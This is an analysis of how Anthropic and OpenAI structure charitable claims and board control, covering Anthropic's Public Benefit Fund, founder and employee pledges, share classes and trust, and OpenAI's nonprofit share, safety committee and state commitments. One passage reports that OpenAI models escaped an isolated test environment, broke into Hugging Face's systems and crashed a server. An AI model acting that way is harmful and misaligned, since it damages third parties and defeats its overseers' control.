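An earlier proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, based the charity's claim on profits instead. It suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, measured as a share of world economic output so that the thresholds would stay meaningful over decades. In one illustrative schedule, a company would give nothing from annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

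World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the first threshold would be $120 billion and the second $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $200 billion would give away $800 million, less than half a percent of its profit. One that earned $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion, or 8.5%. The promise appeals to companies because they will probably never earn that much, so signing costs them almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that companies would sign early, before anyone knew which one would win.

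Profits have an advantage over share prices as a trigger because they provide the cash for the gift. A high share price can rest on expectations that never come true. But a company can postpone its profits for years by spending everything it earns on growth, and can move them between subsidiaries. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. A windfall clause would have paid nothing that year, while stock worth $70 billion could already go to the fund.

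Paying in shares also saves cash, which Anthropic needs for computing. The other stockholders bear the cost through dilution. Anthropic compared the fund with the escalating stock awards that technology companies give their executives, and said it was directing that equity to the public benefit instead. The arithmetic is similar. In 2018, Tesla gave Elon Musk options on 1% of its shares for each of twelve milestones, most of which required a company value far above Tesla's at the time. But unlike the fund, an executive has a contract, and can sue if the company refuses to hand over shares after he meets its conditions.

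### Who decides what the fund gets and gives

The additions are at the board's discretion, so it could add 1% instead of 2% after a milestone, or nothing. At $124.50 a share, 2% of the company would be about 370 million shares worth $46 billion, and by the fifth milestone a single addition would be worth about $250 billion. Stockholders who ignored the plan at the offering might object by then.

The case for leaving the board free is that nobody can foresee Anthropic's condition at each milestone. The company might be raising money, or might have a better way to serve its public benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace the directors it elects if they refused an addition for bad reasons, but nothing obliges it to.

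Anthropic's full ownership of the fund is a less obvious weakness than a skipped addition, but it matters at least as much. According to the filing, the fund's shares are legally outstanding but are not counted as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. The bakery example shows why. If the bakery put five of its 100 ordinary shares in a company it owns and then paid a dividend of $100,000, $5,000 would go to its own subsidiary and remain the bakery's money. The outside stockholders would still own all of the business. They would give up 5% of it only when the subsidiary passed the shares, or the money from selling them, to someone else.

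The same is true of Anthropic. Its stockholders have agreed to a gift but have not yet made it. If another company bought Anthropic before the fund had distributed anything, the shares would be at particular risk, because merger agreements often cancel without payment any shares that a company's subsidiaries hold. An independent charity would be paid for its shares like any other stockholder.

For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes. Once the board approves a governance structure for the fund, managers will take over. 日本時事新聞 lists the first four as Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Jack Clark, another co-founder; and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shah has been a trustee since 2023 and also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.

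Three of the four managers are therefore co-founders of the company whose shares they will give away. They know the company's plans and may care a great deal about the causes. They also have large holdings of their own, which would lose value if the fund sold too many shares at once, and they might prefer grants that make Anthropic look good. Shah has no such stake, but his two roles could conflict. He chairs the trust that elects the directors who decide whether the fund grows, and that trust is supposed to scrutinize the executives who would manage the fund with him. An outsider can't tell how much influence one independent manager would have without knowing whether the managers will decide by majority or unanimously.

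Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Token Runner points out that this promise is in the announcement but not in the October filing. Anthropic has also said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. It could put the formula for additions in its charter, or give an independent charity a warrant on the same terms. Either step would bring the fund much closer to the lock that its arithmetic suggests. Organizing the fund as an LLC instead of a charity also has tax consequences, including for how fast it must pay money out.

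When the fund gives shares to an unrelated charity, they will generally convert into Class A shares, which have one vote each. The recipient would then gain a small say over Anthropic that the fund never had.

### The claim that 20% of Anthropic is for the public

In the announcement, Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would be dedicated to the public good. That figure combines the fund, the co-founders' pledges, and the shares that employees pledge and the company matches. Anthropic did not say how much each contributes, but other figures allow an estimate.

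The fund accounts for 5%, and the co-founders' pledges of 80% of their equity account for about 8%. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the seven founders' holdings at about $99 billion at the last private price, which valued the company at $965 billion. The pledged 80% of those holdings is therefore 8.2% of the company. The share counts reported just before the offering give 7.9%.

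Employees account for most of the remainder. About half of them take part in the donation program. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gives three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If an early engineer pledges 1,000 shares, the company adds 3,000, which brings charity 4,000 and dilutes everyone else. Canelakes also cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and would draw about $53 billion in matches. That average match of 2.3 to 1 implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock came from people with the higher rate. Together, the pledges and matches are about 800 million shares, or 4.7% of the June total.

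These estimates add up to about 18%. Rounding could explain most of the difference from Anthropic's 20%, and TechCrunch's estimate of the employee pledges may also be too low. After the offering, the same shares were about 16% of a larger company.

Some of the pledges are much more reliable than others. The co-founders' pledges are the largest part, and Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders made them when they started the company and have reputations to protect, but each can change the amount, the recipients and the date, or withdraw. A founder could also die or divorce before giving anything. The value of the pledges will keep changing with the stock price. It rose from nearly $80 billion in October to $112 billion at the offering price less than a month later.

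The matching program is further along. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter of 2026 and almost 28 million more after the end of September. At the offering price, these shares were worth about $4.9 billion. The company recorded a matching expense of $2.1 billion in the first nine months of the year, about 6% of its operating costs, compared with $541 million in all of 2025. In the filing, the company warns investors that decisions made for public benefit may reduce revenue or earnings per share in some periods. As long as the program continues, an employee's pledge creates a claim on the company without directors having to approve each case.

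Even matched shares may take time to do any good. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will then put them in donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but need not pay anything to working charities in any given year.

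### What investors give up

| Design | Trigger | Size | How binding | Holder or recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capped profit, 2019–2025 | Investors and staff reach their caps | Everything above the caps | Contract, until the owners replaced it | OpenAI's nonprofit |
| OpenAI warrant | Share price up more than tenfold after 15 years | Undisclosed, probably at least 5% of the company | Contract that both sides can amend | OpenAI Foundation |
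| Public Benefit Fund, first shares | None | 5%, or 4.6% after the offering | Contributed, but to Anthropic's own subsidiary | Public Benefit Fund |
| Public Benefit Fund, additions | Each 50% rise in the share price, if sustained | Up to 2% each time | Board's discretion | Public Benefit Fund |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | None; each founder chooses when | 80% of their equity, about 8% of the company | Revocable | Undecided |
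| Anthropic employee matching | An employee pledges shares | One or three shares for each one pledged | Company program | Charities and donor-advised funds |
| Windfall clause, proposed 2020 | Annual profit above 0.1% of world output | 1% to 50% of profit above each threshold | Contract, if a company signed one | To be agreed |

Investors object that all such terms reduce their returns in the outcomes that justify the risk. A venture capital fund might put $10 million into each of twenty young companies, lose everything on nineteen and make 100 times its money on the last, turning $200 million into $1 billion. If the successful company had capped investors' returns at ten times their money, the fund would get back only $100 million and lose half of what it invested. An investor who expected this would demand a bigger stake at the start or invest elsewhere. Employees who take stock instead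 of a higher salary object for much the same reason.

How serious this is depends on the size of the claim. Suppose that, without any additions to the Public Benefit Fund, Anthropic's share price would rise tenfold, from $83 to $830. Five additions of 2% would increase the number of shares by about 10% and lower the price to about $752. An investor who bought at the offering would make 9.1 times their money instead of 10, or 15.8% a year over 15 years instead of 16.6%. That difference seems very unlikely to deter many people who wanted the shares. The size of a cap matters too, since a cap of ten times would have ruined the venture fund, while a cap of 100 times would not have hurt it at all.

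Defenders of these terms also argue that investors are not the only people taking a risk. Workers may lose their jobs to AI, and everyone is exposed if a powerful system causes serious harm, yet most of them own no shares. A claim on extreme gains compensates the public when AI has changed the economy most. This is a good argument for having some claim, but it gives no basis for deciding how large the claim should be, and a charity's grants may not reach the people who were harmed.

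Investors have accepted such terms in some cases and resisted them in others. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI under terms that capped its profits, but when OpenAI needed much larger sums, new investors wanted the caps removed. Anthropic's offering sold at $83 a share, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, even though the filing had disclosed the additions to the fund. Those buyers accepted a claim that could take several percent of the company from them, but only if directors later chose to use it.

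## The share through which OpenAI's nonprofit chooses the board

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, because it alone holds a special class of stock called OpenAI Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N). The Foundation keeps this power however small its percentage stake becomes. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports that OpenAI Group's charter authorized 17,870,000,001 common shares in October 2025. The one share above the round number is probably the Class N share.

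### How the share works

The Foundation's board can appoint directors to OpenAI Group's board without a vote by the other stockholders, and can remove them at any time. OpenAI Group's directors supervise the chief executive, approve funding rounds and do most of what a company's board normally does. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so investors have no part in appointments to either board.

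The charter also gives the Foundation several vetoes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and the Foundation agreed to just before the recapitalization, quotes most of them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors, or to amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately hurts the Class N holder.

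These vetoes protect the company's structure but leave most other decisions to the directors. The Foundation has no separate veto over a data-center contract, a lobbying campaign or the sale of shares that carry no vote on directors. To stop one of these, it has to persuade the directors it appointed or replace them.

The Foundation has all of these rights only while it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum does not prevent the Foundation's board from giving up that stock.

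### What other stockholders can do

*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) describes the Foundation's control over who sits on the board as "almost complete". The exception is that stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

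OpenAI Group's board had nine members in September 2026, so stockholders could remove at most three in a year. The Foundation would then fill any vacant seats, and nothing in the memorandum stops it from naming the same people again. Stockholders could use this power to punish directors they thought too devoted to the mission, but not to put their own candidates on the board.

A two-thirds vote is also hard to reach while the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares. Suppose that each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation has 22% of them, roughly its stake after the March 2026 funding round. Removal would then need the votes of more than 85% of the shares held by everyone else. The other stockholders could not reach that without Microsoft, whose stake would be about 23% if it has neither bought nor sold since the recapitalization. If the Foundation sold all its shares to other investors,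 removal would need only two thirds of the other stockholders' votes, which they could reach without Microsoft.

The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore give some protection to the directors it appoints, even though it does not need those shares to appoint them. Acquisitions could weaken that protection, because the charter lets OpenAI Group issue Class B shares without the Foundation's approval when it uses them to buy another company. Those shares appear to carry a vote on directors.

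### Selling the stake and keeping the board

Bracy and Aguilar point out that the Foundation could sell its entire equity stake and still control the board. The stake would sell for about $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, or about $275 billion at OpenAI's later target of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation would then own nothing in the company except its warrant but would still appoint all the directors, a control gap of 100 percentage points.

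One advantage of this arrangement is that dilution cannot end the Foundation's control, as it eventually would if that control rested on a majority built on extra votes per share. The Foundation can also sell stock when it needs cash for grants or thinks the price is high, without losing its say over the board.

Selling stock could even improve the Foundation's judgment on safety, since it would lose less money by delaying a model. But it would keep its warrant, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

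The case against is that a controller with no money at stake can be careless with other people's money. If OpenAI Group's board wasted $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $22 billion if it held 22% of the company, but almost nothing if it had sold its stake. In an ordinary company, investors could vote out the board or sell to a bidder who would replace it. OpenAI's investors cannot choose a new board, and a bidder would need the Foundation's approval to buy the company. Investors can sell their shares, which lowers the price and makes it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money, but that would hardly affect the Foundation if it had already sold its stake.

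Some investors might not be able to sell either. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported in May 2026 that a group of state attorneys general had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock offerings. The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" once OpenAI was public, because the pooled funds they invest in would hold its stock.

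The strength of this objection depends on the decision. Insulation from investors works as its designers intended when the board halts a dangerous model at great cost, but it mainly protects the directors when the board overpays for an acquisition.

### Who decides on safety

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance stockholders' interests against the public's, like the directors of any PBC. But on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain locates this rule in OpenAI Group's charter, in the article on public benefit, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's approval.

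The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and chief executive Sam Altman was a committee member. The committee can now require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

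The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get. The agreements with the attorneys general do not bar the committee's other members from the company's board.

Outsiders can't tell how far the committee's authority extends. Bracy and Aguilar note that the charter does not define safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. Delaying a model that could help hackers plainly falls within those powers, but lobbying against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

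The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed a model many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. It is hard to judge whether the committee ever hurt the company much without knowing which models were delayed or for how long.

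A more difficult case came that July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI resumed similar tests on July 7, three days after the models had crashed an internal server.

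The power to halt a release was of little use here, because the damage happened during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it is not clear whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI had it oversee the investigation afterwards. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Part-time directors can refuse to approve a model the company brings to them, but they are badly placed to discover a problem the company has missed or decided to tolerate.

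### What the attorneys general can enforce

Much of this structure exists because two state officials insisted on it. Under OpenAI's plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects but not the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 commitments before they agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

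| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and can remove them | Foundation, as holder of OpenAI Class N; both attorneys general | In force while the Foundation holds the stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Foundation and possibly other large stockholders; attorneys general through their oversight of the Foundation | In the charter, but OpenAI has not published a definition of its scope |
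| Safety committee can halt releases | Foundation, under its contract; attorneys general if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty | Two formal delays, according to Kolter |
| Committee's chair and a second director serve only on the Foundation's board | Both attorneys general | Kolter and, since September, Paul Christiano |
| Company gives the Foundation staff, technology and other support without charge | Foundation, under its contract; both attorneys general | Contract not public |
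| Independent directors form a majority of OpenAI Group's board | Both attorneys general | OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent |
| Company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Both attorneys general | No report by early September |
| Advance notice of major changes in control | Both attorneys general | No known change that required notice |

California can take a dispute over its memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement is only between the state and OpenAI, so customers, investors and rival charities have no right to sue under it. It has no end date, but a future attorney general and the Foundation could agree to terminate it.

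The attorneys general can also act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, such neglect includes failing to remove company directors who undermine the mission, or letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This gives the states some influence over the business, though a court would first have to accept that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty.

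The notice rule gives the states time to object but no veto. The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, an amendment that materially reduces Class N's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not start until the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

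That list does not include a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell all of them without giving this notice, unless the buyer gained control of the company. Giving up its Class N stock is not listed by name either, but would almost certainly count as a change of control.

### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026, which brought the number of shared directors to nine. These nine are OpenAI Group's entire board. Most of the Foundation directors who decide whether to replace the company's directors are therefore voting on their own seats.

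OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who see the company's plans every month know more than a separate charity board would, and two boards that distrusted each other could make a fast-moving company hard to run.

But the overlap between the two boards makes the share less effective at its main purpose. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to hire and fire directors is meaningless if the shared directors are loyal primarily to the company. The share would then mostly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Blocking a hostile bidder can protect a charity's mission, but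 it equally protects the existing management.

The nonprofit's board removed Altman in 2023, though only for a few days, and its safety committee has since delayed models. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, therefore went too far when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But he is right that having a legal power is weak evidence that people will use it.

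Several directors also have business interests that could affect their judgment, and Not For Private Gain lists six of the nine. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer, and Nubank and BNY are customers on a smaller scale. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Only Altman is an employee, so OpenAI Group's board can treat the other eight as independent if it decides that their outside interests do not compromise them. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent and received no response (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

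The attorneys general's main remedy was to have the OpenAI Foundation add, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director who would serve only on its board. The Foundation met the deadline seven weeks early, announcing on September 9, 2026, that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its safety committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

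Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's version is less clear. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and OpenAI itself had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, adding a newcomer did not strictly comply. Adding Christiano left nine directors on both boards, while moving an existing director would have left eight.

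Christiano may still be a better choice for the committee than any director the Foundation could have moved. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% over the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

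### Changing the terms

To weaken the Class N stock, OpenAI Group's board would normally propose a charter amendment and put it to the stockholders. The Foundation would notify the attorneys general, wait at least 21 days and then approve the change in writing. Investors can't use this process to force an amendment, however much of the company they own.

The Foundation's own directors could do it more easily. The nine people who would propose the amendment at OpenAI Group also hold nine of the Foundation's eleven board seats, and six votes are a majority there. Kolter and Christiano could both oppose it and still lose. If the other stockholders agreed, the attorneys general would be the only outsiders who could stop it, and they would need to go to court. The share is therefore strong protection against investors, but much weaker protection against directors who come to agree with them.

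A change is most likely at an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, because companies usually adopt a new charter when they list. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering, and has asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives during the process.

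### The letter to the SEC and the planned offering

The Associated Press reported on June 8, 2026, that OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public (*OpenAI files preliminary SEC paperwork for IPO*). A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's description of its risks before investors can see it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, then wrote to the SEC to demand full disclosure of the risks in OpenAI's governance.

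Bracy and Aguilar, who both belong to the coalition, explained its reasoning that July. They said buyers might not realize that a charity controls the company, that its directors must put a mission ahead of the share price, or that the charity could sell its stake and stay in charge. They wanted the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed these facts. The letter describes the Foundation's independence from investors as a danger to investors, although the coalition's main complaint has been that the Foundation is not independent enough. Both concerns can be valid, and fuller disclosure would help with each.

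Bracy and Aguilar also reported that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. The confirmation does not mean that the state has found a breach. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another coalition member, urged the attorney general to revisit his 2025 agreement before the offering, in a statement from the Economic Security Project.

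OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government about the separate letter from state attorneys general. A year earlier, in May 2025, it had defended its structure in a letter to California's attorney general while critics were petitioning the state to intervene. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had consulted civic leaders and both states before deciding that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder.

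OpenAI has since delayed the offering. Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November, Kitson reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected it to be ready in 2027 (2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December 1, the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI had also cut the private funding it was seeking from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. The Foundation's control is unlikely to be the main reason, since investors had committed $122 billion in March under the same terms.

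## The trust and share classes that choose Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has enough votes to decide the other three. Outside investors supplied nearly all of Anthropic's capital but cannot fill any seat on their own.

The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which has no economic rights. The trust controls four sevenths of the board and owns none of the company's value, so its control gap is 57 percentage points. This arrangement protects the trust's influence but secures no money for charity. The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' and employees' pledges are separate, and the trust owns none of them.

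### The trustees and their powers

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with rules that insulate them from any financial interest in the company. According to Zinner, a majority of the existing trustees appoints each new trustee after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Stockholders have no vote on these appointments. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

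Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October 2026 and one vacancy. The four were Shah, the chair; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. Half of the trustees had therefore served for less than six months at the time of the offering.

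The trustees can advise the company and elect and remove its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They also can't give the directors orders, because the directors owe their duties to the company. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to either persuade the directors to block its release or replace them with people who would.

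The trust's right to advance notice is meant to help because a company can release a model faster than the trust can replace directors. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter entitled the trustees to be told beforehand about certain board actions that could materially affect the business. loops, who read the charter in force in October 2026, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The decision that worries critics most is a release to ordinary customers, which is not obviously a transfer of the model, so the trustees might have no right to advance notice of it.

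OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power here, because it can halt a release itself. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law program at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board on such a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic created Class T when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. At first, the trust could elect one of five directors. Morley and colleagues explained that this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money. Until the trust could elect a third director, the other directors could outvote the ones it chose.

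The board later grew to seven, and Zinner says the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026. The trust filled the fourth seat in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its other three appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur whom it appointed first, in 2024. loops inferred by elimination that the trust had appointed Liddell, since the announcement of his appointment did not mention the trust.

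Kreps resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had still not filled his seat, though it was entitled to. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Dario Amodei and the two other directors the trust had not chosen could prevail over the trust's three on most questions.

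During this period, Anthropic asked stockholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. A Delaware company's board has to adopt a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and Amodei could hardly have broken a tie about his own voting power. If the seat was still empty when the board voted, the trust's three directors could probably have stopped the proposal by opposing it together, but they evidently did not. They may have thought that committed founders would protect the mission better than public investors, but this is the clearest case so far in which they could have resisted the founders.

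### The five classes of stock

The charter that took effect with the November 2026 offering has five classes, which separate economic rights from control rights almost completely.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share on general matters; the whole class has 49.9% of the total | Full | The public, founders, employees and other investors |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund |
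| T | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with an extra approval step for one; no general vote | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) |
| F | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | None | LLC owned by the seven co-founders (one share) |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

Anthropic's Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon and Google can't vote their combined 28% on general matters, but unaffiliated buyers of those shares generally could.

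The offering left the trust with the same four seats but changed who fills the other three. Before the offering, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. loops thought Razavi's seat probably also came with powers under an unpublished agreement with investors. Her approval mattered for some new issues of stock, because issuing it without her consent could trigger anti-dilution terms. The general vote now decides all three seats, and the founders have the majority in it, so they now control the only seat that investors could fill themselves.

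This makes a coalition of investors a much smaller threat to the trust than it was in 2023, and it makes the founders more important as allies and as possible opponents.

### How one share decides three seats

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its votes rise and fall with the number of Class A shares, so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If A is the number of Class A shares that can vote, the votes of the Class F share are

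A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 × A

If there are 12 billion Class A shares, which is probably close to the true number, the Class F share has about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 13.05 billion, which is still 50.1% of the total. Even if every Class A holder voted for the same rival candidate, the founders' candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The Class F share also has 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else that stockholders decide, except the election of the trust's directors.

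The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which fills a minority of the board's seats. The trust has no general vote but fills four sevenths of the seats. Because one figure measures votes and the other measures board seats, they can't be meaningfully added or compared.

Without Class F, the founders would have had little power in a public company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a person close to Anthropic who put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive. If the founders' votes depended on their shares, every gift under their 80% pledges would reduce their influence, so they would have a reason to put off giving.

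Class F removes that conflict. According to Lichtenberg, each co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the founders' vote. A co-founder who began with 240 million shares would keep 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offering price. If all seven did this, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote. The founders, who are private individuals rather than a charitable owner, would then have a control gap of almost 50 percentage points.

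### What happens as founders leave

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. A majority of those who remain decides how to vote it, so four votes are enough while all seven remain. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal and 40% oppose it, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40%, so the majority of public stockholders' votes decides the outcome.

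As founders leave, those who stay gain power. Three can decide the vote when five are left, and two can when three are left. Class F ends only after the number of the seven founders still in the LLC has been below three for 90 days, so two people could eventually choose three directors and settle almost every stockholder vote. The share has no fixed end date, and the youngest founders could keep it in force for decades if at least three of the group stayed.

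Once Class F ends, the Class A holders elect the three directors, with one vote per share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, explains that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Only two or three of the seven seats will come up for election in a normal year. Many companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly given them up because they make directors less responsive to stockholders.

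The trust's position should strengthen at that point. It would still elect four directors, and it would face thousands of scattered stockholders instead of a small group of founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it afterwards. Class T has no expiry date, so the trustees could in principle wait. But by then the founders may have shaped the company for twenty years, including the years when it develops its most consequential systems.

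### The seat that can go to an employee vote

The trust freely chooses who fills three of its seats. Its choice for the fourth goes to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee for approval. If the committee refuses, the employees vote on the matter.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a company to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. KSL reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company. The exemption allows Amodei to help decide whether to accept one of the trust's choices.

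The trust cannot get a majority on the seven-seat board without the conditional seat. Suppose the trustees wanted a board that would replace the chief executive after a dispute over safety. They could fill three seats with people who agreed, and the founders could fill three with people who disagreed, so the director in the conditional seat would decide. If the committee rejected the trust's candidate for that seat, employees would determine whether the trust got its majority.

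Nobody knows how such a vote would go. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, its employees revolted and he was back within days. Anthropic's employees might also support a founder they know over trustees they have never met. Most own stock, which gives them a financial reason to avoid a crisis. But many joined because they were worried about AI, and they may know more about a dangerous model than the trustees do. Sending the decision to employees is still a better safeguard than giving the committee a simple veto, which would let executives reject every candidate until the trust offered one they liked.

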